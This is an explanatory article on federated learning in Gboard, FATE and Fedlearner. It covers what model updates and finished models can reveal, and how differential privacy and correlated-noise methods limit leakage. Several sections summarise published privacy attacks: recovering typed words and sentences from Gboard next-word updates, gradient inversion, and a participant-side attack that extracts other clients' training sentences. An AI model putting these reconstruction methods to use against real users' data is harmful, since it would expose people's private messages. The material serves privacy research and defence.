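# Federated learning in Gboard, FATE and Fedlearner: what each system protects and what it leaves exposed

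## What the three systems train, and who takes part

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many phones or companies, without pooling the raw data. Each participant computes a result from its own data and sends it out, and a server or a partner company combines the results to improve the model. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2016. Google has since used it for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and text selection on Android phones, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals have trained on medical records this way and banks on fraud data.

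Gboard, Google's keyboard app, trains models on what people type. FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler) is open-source software from WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and Fedlearner is open-source software from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Both are for companies that want to train a model together but cannot or will not share their customer records with each other.

### One round of federated averaging

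A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. In federated averaging, a server sends the current parameters to the participants. Each participant adjusts them on its own data and sends back the change, called its model update, and the server averages the updates.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, w, which is its guess at the number of words in a typed message. It starts at w = 2, and three people take part. A has typed 10 messages with an average of 5 words, B 30 messages with an average of 1 word, and C 60 messages with an average of 3.5 words. Each phone computes the average squared error of w on its own messages and adjusts w slightly to reduce it. The slope of that error is 2 × (w − the phone's average message length), and the phone changes w by −0.1 times the slope. For A the slope is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, so A's update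 is +0.6.

| Participant | Messages | Average length | Model update | Messages × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.0 | +0.6 | +6 |
| B | 30 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| C | 60 | 3.5 | +0.3 | +18 |

The server adds up the last column and divides by the 100 messages to get +0.18, so the new model is w = 2.18. It sends this value out to start the next round. The average over all 100 messages is 2.9, and each round moves w a fifth of the remaining distance toward it, so w is about 2.80 after ten rounds. Without the weights, w would approach 3.17 instead, because A's ten messages would count as much as C's sixty.

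Since each phone took a single step, the result equals what one computer with all hundred messages would have calculated. Real participants train models with up to millions of parameters and usually take many steps before they report, which makes the match only approximate. The server never received any of the messages, but anyone who sees A's +0.6 and knows the starting value and the step size can calculate A's average of five words.

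*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, describes the same loop at full scale. In each round, the server samples hundreds to thousands of available phones. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it on its own typing data and uploads an update. The server immediately averages the updates and saves a new version of the model. After enough rounds, engineers may compress the final version, test its quality and release it to keyboard users.

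### Splitting data by rows or by columns

Averaging works in this example because all three phones hold the same kind of data and train the same parameter. Companies often hold different facts about the same people, so they need another method. Suppose a bank and an online shop have four customers in common.

| Customer | Monthly income, thousands (bank) | Loan overdue? (bank) | Returned orders (shop) |
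|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | no | 1 |
| Ben | 2.2 | yes | 6 |
| Chen | 4.1 | no | 0 |
| Dora | 2.5 | no | 3 |

In horizontal federated learning, participants hold the same kinds of data about different people. For example, one bank might have complete rows for Ana and Ben, and another might have complete rows for Chen and Dora. Each bank could train the whole model on its own rows, and a server could average their updates. Typing data on different people's phones is also split horizontally.

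In vertical federated learning, participants hold different features of the same people, as the bank and the shop do here. Neither can train the whole model alone, so there is no common update to average. Instead, each company keeps the parameters for its own columns and computes a partial score. In this example, the bank's parameter is −0.2 per thousand of income, the shop's is +0.3 per returned order, and a total above zero predicts an overdue loan. For Ben, the bank computes −0.44 and the shop +1.8. The total is +1.36, which correctly predicts an overdue loan. For Dora, the partial scores are −0.5 and +0.9, and the total of +0.4 wrongly predicts an overdue loan.

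To correct the mistake, the shop has to lower its parameter, and for that it needs a signal about the error that depends on whether Dora paid on time, which the bank wants to keep private. Most of the techniques in vertical learning exist to deal with this problem. The two companies must also first work out which customers they share, a step that horizontal learning can skip.

The company that holds the labels, meaning the outcomes to predict, is the active party. A company that supplies features but has no labels is a passive party. FATE calls the active party the "guest" and the passive party the "host". In the WeBank slides *FATE*, Tao Fan (范涛) describes a case in which only WeBank knows who fell behind on a loan, and the partner company has useful features that it cannot expose. The partner cannot build the model alone because it has no labels.

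Federated transfer learning is for participants whose datasets have few people and few features in common. It uses what a model has learned from one participant's data to help with another's.

### Phones and companies

In the Gboard system that Google has been replacing, a phone counted as available only when it was on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Daly and colleagues followed a Japanese language model trained on that system for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. During that time 35.5 million phones were available, and 8.5 million of them (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available when few others were, were most likely to be selected, so the model learned from a skewed sample of users.

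The phones are also nearly anonymous. According to the white paper, each one presents a token that shows it runs genuine software but contains no device identifier, and Google's service discards the token and the network address before combining the updates. Users can switch off participation in Gboard's settings. These measures protect privacy, but they leave the server with little information about each phone and no assurance that the same phone will take part again.

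A federation of companies might have two members or thirty. They know each other, have signed a contract, and run their servers all day. They can therefore sue each other, hold long-term encryption keys, and exchange messages thousands of times during one training run. Several FATE protocols would be unworkable on phones because they rely on such participants, while Gboard's methods need far more participants than two companies can supply.

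### Gboard

Gboard was among the earliest adopters of federated learning at Google. It mainly uses the method to train small language models, which estimate the next word from the words before it. The keyboard uses these models to predict the next word, complete phrases (a feature called smart compose) and re-rank the candidate words it offers while someone types. Google has also trained small classifiers that determine when the keyboard should correct a keystroke or a word.

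By February 2023 such language models served typing features in ten languages and regional varieties, including US, British and Indian English, Norwegian and Russian. Google trained them with DP-FTRL, an algorithm that limits how much a model can learn from any one user. The largest model that Daly and colleagues report from Google's newer training system has 10 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has.

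In that newer system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates themselves, and Google's servers process the data inside protected hardware. This hardly counts as federated learning if the term means that raw data stays on the device and the computation travels to it. In 2024, Google's researchers had already proposed a different definition, based on principles, which leaves open how devices and servers divide the work. It says that clients should keep control of their data, of which programs may use it, and of how anonymous the results are. The 2026 system meets that definition if the hardware works as intended.

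Gboard has the best evidence of real use of the three systems. Google's engineers have published dates, languages, round counts and results from live tests on millions of users. This evidence comes from Google itself, but it is specific enough for others to question.

### FATE

WeBank's AI department released FATE as open source in early 2019. The paper *FATE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the month as January, while the project documentation page *An Industrial Grade Federated Learning Framework* gives it as February. In June 2019 the project joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software.

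FATE has a broader scope than the other two systems. It handles horizontal, vertical and transfer learning, and its models include linear and logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum like the bank-and-shop score into a probability. Boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Credit and marketing departments like them because they do well on tables of customer data. FATE's encrypted version of boosted trees is SecureBoost. A later module, FATE-LLM, adds horizontal training for large language models such as LLaMA, according to AMiner's *2023 联邦学习全球研究与应用趋势报告* (2023), a Chinese survey of federated learning research and products.

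Liu and colleagues list uses in finance, health care, recommendation and speech recognition. In one of them, WeBank and Tencent built a stroke-prediction model on FATE and placed it on Tencent's cloud so that several hospitals could select useful features and train together. According to AMiner, two banks outside FATE's founding group, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Everbright Bank, each built the algorithms and framework of their own federated platforms on FATE in 2022.

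Some of the larger numbers for FATE are weak evidence of actual use. Liu and colleagues write that it supports more than 30 enterprise participants at once and billions of samples, but they are describing the software's capacity and don't identify a federation of that size. Their figure of over 300 companies is for the FATE "community", which includes mailing list and WeChat subscribers. Two years later, AMiner counted 1,200 companies, many of which presumably never trained a model with FATE. Development has also slowed. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *federated-learning*, an index of open-source code, showed no change to FATE's main repository for six months.

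### Fedlearner

ByteDance open-sourced Fedlearner in early 2020. The README of *Fedlearner*, a GitHub fork of the original project, describes its purpose as "joint modeling of data distributed between institutions". The two companies in a Fedlearner project each install the same modules on their own machines, and the two installations communicate through proxies.

Fedlearner's clearly documented model family is the neural network, split between two parties. CCZoo's *Vertical Federated Learning*, a guide to running Fedlearner on protected hardware, uses the example of a media platform that shows an online shop's adverts and charges the shop for each sale that follows. The platform, the passive party, knows what its users look at, and the shop, the active party, knows who bought. During training, the platform runs its data through the lower layers of the network and sends the shop the output,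 a list of numbers for each customer. The shop runs the upper layers, compares the prediction with the label, and returns the error signal that the platform uses to adjust its layers. Fedlearner builds on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and the demonstration model is a type common in recommendation and advertising. The guide mentions no tree models.

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021), co-written by a ByteDance intern, also uses online advertising as its example. So the company's researchers were studying the risks of this design within about a year of the release.

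Evidence of Fedlearner's production use is thin. AMiner reports in a single sentence that it has real applications in e-commerce, finance and education, but names no customer. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), an academic survey, lists in its bibliography a Chinese news article from November 2020 with a headline claim of a 209% gain in advertising efficiency from Fedlearner. Without a baseline or a definition of efficiency, that figure is a marketing claim.

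ByteDance has published firmer results for a different product, its privacy platform Jeddak. In *Jeddak* (2024), Hong, Zhang and colleagues report that the platform raised a large e-commerce company's conversion rate by more than 10% and improved the AUC of a bank's loan-risk model from 0.63 to 0.76. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.) Jeddak offers federated linear models and boosted trees as well as neural networks. Its results and tree models can't be attributed to Fedlearner, because Hong and colleagues never mention Fedlearner and AMiner lists Jeddak separately, as a closed product from ByteDance's security researchers.

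*bytedance repositories*, an index of ByteDance's own projects, dates Fedlearner's last commit to 16 October 2025. The index also lists changes to other ByteDance projects from June 2026, so Fedlearner had by then gone more than seven months without a commit. Even the October commit may not reflect active development, since 29 of the 94 proposed code changes that Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bytedance / fedlearner issue stats* counted around mid-2023 came from a bot that updates software dependencies. The project looks dormant rather than dead, and a company that adopted it now should expect to maintain it alone.

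### Adversaries, and four questions

Any security claim about these systems depends on how badly the participants may behave. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. In the averaging example, such a server would correctly compute 2.18 but keep a copy of A's +0.6. A malicious adversary may break the rules. A malicious server could fill the rest of A's round with invented participants, then subtract their updates from the total to get A's. A malicious participant could report +60 instead of +0.6, which would raise w to 8.12.

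Liu and colleagues assume that every party in FATE is honest-but-curious. Google's white paper makes the same assumption about the server when it explains the encryption that hides individual updates. The assumption is somewhat plausible between companies, since a partner that tampers with messages risks its contract. Contracts do much less to stop a company from analysing the messages it receives anyway, because this leaves no trace for the other side to find.

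Four questions apply to every protection in these systems:

1. Who sees individual contributions? For Gboard's original design these are the updates from single phones. For a bank and a shop they are the partial scores and error signals for single customers.
2. Who sees the finished model? Authorised Google engineers can open a Gboard model after every round, and the final version goes out to users' phones. In vertical learning each company normally keeps only its own part.
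3. Who must be trusted, and to do what? The answer may be a server operator, a chip maker, or a partner company that has promised not to cheat.
4. Who can check? In Gboard's earlier system, Daly and colleagues write, phone owners could with substantial effort inspect the program on their own device, but had no means of verifying what Google's servers ran.

A protection can resolve one of these without affecting the others. For example, hiding every update from the server does not reduce what the finished model has memorised.

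| System | Participants | Data split | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard | Keyboard users' phones, hundreds to thousands per round; Google runs the server | Horizontal | Small language models for prediction, completion and re-ranking; classifiers that trigger corrections |
| FATE | Companies, banks and hospitals that know each other | Horizontal, vertical and transfer | Linear and logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks, transfer learning; large language models through FATE-LLM |
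| Fedlearner | Two companies, typically a media platform and an advertiser | Vertical | Neural networks split between the two companies |

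## What a model update or a finished model can reveal

Keeping raw data on a phone stops the server from reading it directly. But the phone still sends an update calculated from the data, and keyboard users later receive a model trained on that data. Both can reveal the data. In the averaging example, A's update was enough to work out the average length of A's messages. A next-word model has far more parameters, and some of them belong to particular words.

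### How an update points to the words typed

A next-word model has a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each input word in a table that holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in the vocabulary. To predict the next word, it calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Each word's score includes an output bias, a single parameter that raises or lowers the score regardless of the preceding words.

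Suppose the vocabulary has only four words (feeling, ill, hungry, home) and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.25 at every position. Someone types "feeling ill". The phone trains the model to predict "feeling" at the start of the message and "ill" after "feeling". If it takes one training step on both predictions together, each word's bias changes by this amount:

step size × (times the person typed the word − total probability the model gave it)

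With a step size of 0.1, the result is:

| Word | Times typed | Total probability | Change in output bias | Embedding row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feeling | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | changes |
| ill | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | stays the same |
| hungry | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | stays the same |
| home | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | stays the same |

The biases that rose belong to the two words in the message. The embedding table gives a second clue, because training changes only the rows that the model looked up. (The model predicted "ill" but never had to read it, so that row stays the same.)

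In a vocabulary this small, the sign of the bias change doesn't always show whether a word was typed. In a five-word message, each word would collect a total probability of 1.25, so the bias of a word typed once would fall. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, most get almost no probability at any position, so typing a word once is usually enough to raise its bias.

### The attack on Gboard's next-word model

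Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tried this on Gboard's next-word prediction model, which they extracted from the Android app. Its vocabulary has 9,502 words, plus one entry for all other words. The model uses the same embedding table to read input words and to score possible next words, so training changes every row of the table, and the biases give a clearer signal than the table does.

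They took the position of an honest-but-curious server, which knows the parameters it sent to a phone and the parameters that came back. They made the updates themselves by training the extracted model on sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages, and did not intercept any from real phones.

In one demonstration, researchers trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private". Only the biases for those six words moved in the direction that marks a typed word. Each moved by almost exactly the step size of 0.001, as the formula predicts for a word typed once to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

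The attack stayed accurate on the larger sets, regardless of the number of sentences or the length of training. Its main limit was the model's vocabulary. Names and slang outside it came back only as "unknown word", so the recovered text was partly redacted. Suliman and Leith therefore suggest that a carefully chosen dictionary could be a useful defence.

A list of words is not yet a message, so they used the updated model to put the words in order:

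1. Start a sentence with one of the recovered words.
2. Let the updated model choose the most probable next word, allowing only recovered words, and continue to the end of the sentence.
3. Do the same from every other recovered word. This produces far more sentences than the person typed.
4. Calculate how much more probable each sentence is under the updated model than under the original one, and keep those with the largest relative gain.

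The reconstructions improved as the simulated phone trained for longer, from 50 passes over its data to 1,000, because the model fitted the messages more closely. Even 50 passes is a lot of work for a phone. After a single training step, word order was harder to recover, but exaggerating the update by adding a multiple of it to the model sometimes still produced good sentences.

Suliman and Leith also tested two countermeasures. Splitting the data into small batches made little difference. Random noise had more effect, but how much depended on where they added it. Noise at every training step made the attack pick up words nobody had typed. In one run with 256 sentences, it extracted about 600 words, only about 300 of them real. But the false words had smaller changes than the real ones, and a simple cut-off removed most of them. Noise added once, to the finished update, stopped the attack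 when it was large enough, but they report that noise strong enough to destroy the reconstructed sentences also destroyed the model's usefulness.

Their tests show that a small amount of noise added on the phone is not enough to stop this attack. Their conclusion that differential privacy is not an effective defence against it is too broad, because they did not first cap the size of the update, as a formal guarantee requires, or calibrate the noise to any stated level of privacy.

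Google began training a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with differential privacy in February 2022, but in that method the server adds the noise after the updates arrive, so the noise does not protect them from someone who can read them on arrival. Suliman and Leith write that Gboard did not at the time use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates. The remaining barrier was Google's own rules. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, the service does not log individual updates and gives nobody access to them.

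The attack shows what a server operator could have calculated, but it is not evidence that Google did so. Suliman and Leith also point out that most Google telemetry carries an Android ID, which Google can link to a user's account, but they don't show that federated updates carry one.

### Gradient inversion

The gradient is the set of slopes a phone uses to adjust each parameter. Gradient inversion is a more general attack that tries to work backwards from the gradient to the data that produced it. The attacker makes up some data, calculates its gradient, and compares that with the gradient the participant sent. The attacker then adjusts the made-up data to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this until they match.

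In the averaging example, the server has the model's starting value of 2, the step size of 0.1 and A's update of +0.6. It can use these to test guesses about the average length of A's messages. An average of 3 words would give an update of +0.2, 4 words would give +0.4, and 5 words would give +0.6, which matches. This reveals only the average, because ten messages of 5 words produce the same update as five messages of 2 words and five of 8.

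Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *SoK*. If the training data contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other data produces exactly the same gradient. They also found that, in practice, the search fails well before the data reaches that size.

Most of this research uses images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the match improves, but can't change a word slightly in the same way. When Suliman and Leith ran the original method on the short sentence "how are you doing", it returned "how are sure cow".

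Early demonstrations also made the attack easier by often assuming that a participant trained on all its data in one step and sent the raw gradient. In federated averaging, the server usually sees only the total change after many steps. Du and colleagues tested how additional steps affect the attacks, using sets of four or eight tiny images. The attacks produced close copies after one step, but after four steps every reconstruction failed to meet the similarity threshold the researchers had chosen for a recognisable image.

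Other realistic conditions weakened the attacks further:

- **Larger data.** The attacks worked on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and struggled beyond that. Even a fairly good reconstruction of a clock did not show the right time.
- **Later rounds.** Against one image model, the attack failed after about 15 of 100 training rounds.
- **Compressed updates.** Rounding each number in the update to two bits, which also saves bandwidth, blocked the attacks in one test and cost at most 5% in accuracy.

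Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a stronger attack and newer image models. They consider reconstruction unlikely in modern configurations, even when a participant trains on a single image and the attacker already knows its label. This conclusion covers a server that follows the protocol and has no generative model trained on similar data, and they leave open whether it applies to text or tables.

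There are good reasons to think that findings about image models don't carry over to next-word models. Extra local training hides images from gradient inversion, but it made sentences easier to reconstruct in Suliman and Leith's attack on Gboard. That attack succeeds even though Du and colleagues expect text generation to be especially hard to attack, since its gradient builds up word by word. It works because the words a next-word model must predict are the words the person typed. An image classifier predicts only a label, so its output layer reveals much less about the picture.

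Attacks on text have also improved. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a participant instead of the server. A participant that receives the model before and after a round can calculate the average gradient from the difference, then subtract its own share to get the average of everyone else's gradients. The attacker uses this average to find which words occur in the others' text, builds candidate sentences from those words, and calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced. If a candidate's gradient fits, the attacker accepts the sentence and subtracts its contribution, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. The attacker repeats this until no more sentences can be found.

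In the laboratory, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, and every sentence it reported was real. Earlier attacks recovered none exactly from averages of that size. The result depends on each participant sending a single raw gradient and on the attacker seeing two consecutive versions of the model. Gboard does not fit either condition well, because its phones train locally for several steps and may take part only occasionally. A few companies fine-tuning a language model together would be more exposed because they take part in every round. Even a system that shows them only the average could leak whole sentences.

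### What a finished model can memorise

Even if nobody ever sees an update or an average from a training round, the finished model may still contain pieces of the training data. A keyboard that completes "my card number is" with a stranger's card number has leaked that number to whoever typed the phrase.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a test for memorization that inserts a random phrase, called a canary, into the training data and checks whether the finished model assigns it a higher probability than similar phrases that were not there. In one experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on it. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model completed the number.

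They measure memorisation with a quantity called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real one)

The rank is the canary's position when the model orders all the possibilities from most to least probable. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a canary in first place has an exposure of about 30. One in millionth place has an exposure of about 10, and an attacker would have to try a million numbers instead of a billion. In experiments with canaries of this size, extraction always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31.

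Models also memorised real secrets, not only planted phrases. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. Training for too long was not the cause, since the canary was already memorised when the model reached its best performance on new text. Standard techniques against overfitting didn't help, but training with differential privacy cut the canary's exposure from 31 to between 1 and about 3.

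How much a model memorises depends heavily on the amount of training data. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. In a test version trained on a billion, Carlini and colleagues found no sign of memorisation for very rare canaries, and even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A Gboard model that works with whole words has some further protection because it cannot reproduce a number or surname missing from its vocabulary, but it could still memorise an unusual combination of ordinary words.

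Those models were not federated. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025), Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that three simulated participants had trained by federated averaging. They gave it the beginning of a training text and used a plagiarism detector to check whether its continuation resembled any participant's data.

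| Task | Matches the same participant's text | Matches another participant's text | All matches, federated | All matches, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1.53% | 1.45% | 3.99% | 3.42% |
| Question answering | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.92% | 2.15% |
| Summarisation | 0.34% | 0.05% | 0.43% | 0.56% |

Federated training gave more matches than pooled training on two tasks and fewer on the third, so it offered no consistent protection. The detector also counts paraphrases and shared ideas, so these percentages are not rates of leaked secrets. A fourth task, classification, had no matches, but its outputs were too short for the detector to flag. The tests had only three participants, far fewer than Gboard's millions of users but closer to the size of a typical group of companies.

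### Whether updates are personal data

If someone can recover personal information from an update, data protection law may apply to the update as well as to the messages behind it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined this question with Spain's data protection agency. The EDPS's *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) gives no general answer. For each system, the organisation responsible for the data has to assess before training starts whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange.

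The EDPS publication describes federated learning as less risky than sharing the full dataset. It says that reconstructing training data from updates is likely to be difficult, would work for only a fraction of the data, and may be impossible in most cases. But organisations should not assume that updates are anonymous. The finished model should be assessed separately, because attackers may extract training data from it or determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The publication is guidance on a technology and does not commit the EDPS to a policy position.

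The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit makes the same distinction in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It lists among the risks to assess that someone could observe gradients or a single participant's update, and warns separately that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output.

Such assessments can decide whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Although no one had demonstrated an attack on the system, Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights each provider trained locally might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose. The providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues write that the Swedish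 position has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

Companies in vertical learning also have to consider what partial scores and error signals reveal, because these can let a passive party work out the active party's labels.

### Hiding updates and limiting memorisation

The two leaks need different remedies. In the averaging example, secure aggregation would have hidden A's contribution by showing the server only the weighted total of +18. The server would still have computed w = 2.18, so the model would have been the same, including anything it had memorised.

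Noise that the server adds to the average limits how much the finished model can reveal about A, but the server receives A's update of +0.6 before it adds the noise.

Google worked on protecting the finished model first because, according to its white paper, many more people can access a released language model than the training server, which already had strict access controls. Secure aggregation first reached Gboard's users in a small model that decides when to correct a keystroke. In June 2023, Google launched a US English next-word model, its first to combine secure aggregation with protection of the finished model.

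## Differential privacy: limiting what Gboard's models reveal about one user

A next-word model can memorise a phrase that only one person typed. To limit this, Google trains Gboard's models with differential privacy (DP). The server adds random noise during training, so the same data could produce many different models. DP sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's typing can change the probability of each possible model.

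### What ε, δ and ρ limit

Imagine two training runs that are identical, except that A's phone contributes normally in one and sends only zeros in the other. Call the data with A's contribution D, the data without it D′, and the training procedure M. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. S could be all the models that complete "my card number is" with A's number. Suppose training without A's data produces such a model one time in a million. With ε = 0.994, training with A's data can produce one at most 2.7 times in a million. With ε = 8.9, the limit is about 7,300 times in a million. The δ is a small allowance for results that exceed the factor, and Google sets it to 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

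This is user-level DP, because the two datasets differ in everything A's phone contributed. Example-level DP covers only a single training example, which may not be enough when one person contributes many (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*). If someone types the same address fifty times, removing one example still leaves forty-nine copies in the data. Federated learning suits user-level DP because each phone already condenses all its data into one update.

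ε also limits what an observer can learn about whether A took part. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000. With ε = 0.994, they can rise to 2.7 to 1,000, so A's participation remains very unlikely. With ε = 8.9, they can rise to about 7.3 to 1, a probability of 88%. A limit that high rules out little on its own.

Google's engineers do their accounting with another measure, ρ, from a version of DP called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). For each possible result s, let

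L = ln(Pr[M(D) = s] / Pr[M(D′) = s])

This is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing s changes the observer's odds. Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α > 1 and with s drawn from M(D),

E[e^((α−1)L)] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ)

and again the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The right-hand side is what a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ would give, so ρ limits both the average of L and the chance of very large values. It is convenient for training because it adds up: if one computation costs a user 0.1 and another costs 0.2, together they cost at most 0.3.

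The definition implies that L exceeds ρ + t with a probability of at most e^(−t²/4ρ). Setting this probability equal to δ gives the standard conversion:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Google's first Gboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee had ρ = 0.81. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives ε = 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03) ≈ 9.45. Google reports ε = 8.9 for the same model because it uses a tighter conversion.

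### One round of private training

Private training changes federated averaging in two places. Each phone limits the size of its update, and the server adds noise to the sum:

1. Each phone trains the model on its own data and calculates its update.
2. The phone measures the size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. If this exceeds a fixed maximum, the clip norm, the phone scales the whole update down to the maximum.
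3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
4. The server adds random noise from a normal distribution to every parameter of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation equal to the clip norm times a number called the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides the result by the number of phones and uses it to change the model.

In the averaging example, the updates were +0.6, −0.2 and +0.3. With a clip norm of 0.3, A's update shrinks to +0.3 and the others stay the same, for a sum of +0.4. The server no longer weights the updates by the number of messages, since that would let one person change the sum by more than the clip norm. A can change the sum by at most 0.3, whatever A typed.

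Google used a noise multiplier of 7 for most Gboard models, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 2.1, enough to hide a sum of 0.4 from three phones. With 6,500 phones, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, while the average update could still be around 0.1.

The clip norm must suit the model, because a low one discards useful information and a high one requires more noise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tested a method that estimates the median update size during training, adds noise to that estimate, and adjusts the clip norm to match. It worked for British English but failed for German, where the model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. They generally used the method in small trial runs and then fixed the clip norm for the actual training run.

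Taking part in one round with independent noise adds ρ = 1/(2 × 7²), or about 0.01, to a phone's privacy loss. That amount is small, but the noise from thousands of rounds accumulates in the model.

### Why Google cannot sample phones at random

DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, chooses the participants of each round uniformly at random, which lets it add less noise. An observer who does not know whether a user took part in a round learns less about that user from the result. According to *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021), the noise can shrink roughly in proportion to the share of the data used in each round. Gboard in Spain had about 4.2 million users, so a round of 6,500 phones would allow about 650 times less noise.

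Google cannot meet the condition, because the number of available phones varies widely over the day and those available are not a random sample. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when exactly 1,000 are available. The server must either take all of them, so the selection isn't random, or wait for more to become available.

Google had trained Gboard models with clipping and independent noise since 2020. Tests on those models ruled out some forms of memorisation, but without random sampling Google could not give a meaningful formal guarantee. Letting phones choose at random when to connect would have required complex changes to its production system.

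### Noise that cancels out

Kairouz and colleagues developed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that needs no random sampling. It uses the fact that the model after any round depends on the running total of all updates so far, so errors in individual rounds matter little if they cancel out in the total.

If the server adds independent noise in each round, the running total after four rounds contains four separate pieces of noise. With DP-FTRL, the server instead groups rounds into blocks arranged as a tree and adds one piece of noise to each block's sum. Four rounds give seven blocks: each single round, rounds 1–2, rounds 3–4, and rounds 1–4. The server then builds every running total from as few blocks as possible.

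| Running total after | Blocks the server adds | Pieces of noise, tree | Pieces of noise, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 1–2 | 1 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 1–2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 4 | 1–4 | 1 | 4 |

When the server updates the model in round 4, it subtracts the noise it added earlier for blocks "1–2" and "3" and adds the noise of block "1–4".

In a four-round tree, an update from round 1 appears in three blocks ("1", "1–2" and "1–4"), so each block needs three times the noise variance to protect the update equally well. This makes the tree worse than independent noise for four rounds, but it is better for long runs. With 2,048 rounds, each update appears in 12 blocks and no running total needs more than 11, so the variance of a total is at most 12 × 11 = 132 units, compared with up to 2,048 for independent noise.

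Matrix factorisation generalises this idea. Write the updates as a matrix X with one row per round, and let A be a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that AX contains the running totals. The server splits A into two matrices, A = BC. It adds independent noise Z to CX and multiplies the result by B:

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

The totals come out exact except for the noise BZ. For four rounds, one possible split is:

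```
     A                  B                      C
1  0  0  0     1    0    0    0      1    0    0    0
1  1  0  0  =  1/2  1    0    0   ×  1/2  1    0    0
1  1  1  0     1/2  1/2  1    0      1/4  1/2  1    0
1  1  1  1     1/2  1/2  1/2  1      1/8  1/4  1/2  1
```

With this split, the server adds fresh noise in each round and subtracts half of the previous round's fresh noise. The columns of C determine how much noise privacy requires. The squares in the first column sum to 1.33, so the fresh noise must have 1.33 times the variance of independent noise for the same privacy. The rows of B determine how much of that noise reaches each total, and the squares in the last row sum to 1.75. The largest variance of any total is therefore 1.33 × 1.75 ≈ 2.3, compared with 4 for independent noise.

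*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a family of splits that includes this one. In a run of n rounds, subtracting a fraction 1 − 1/√n of the previous noise is a good choice. The next table shows the largest variance in any running total at the same level of privacy, if each phone takes part only once.

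| Method | 4 rounds | 2,048 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 4 | 2,048 |
| Tree | 6 | 132 |
| Subtracting a fraction of the previous noise | 2.3 | 46 |

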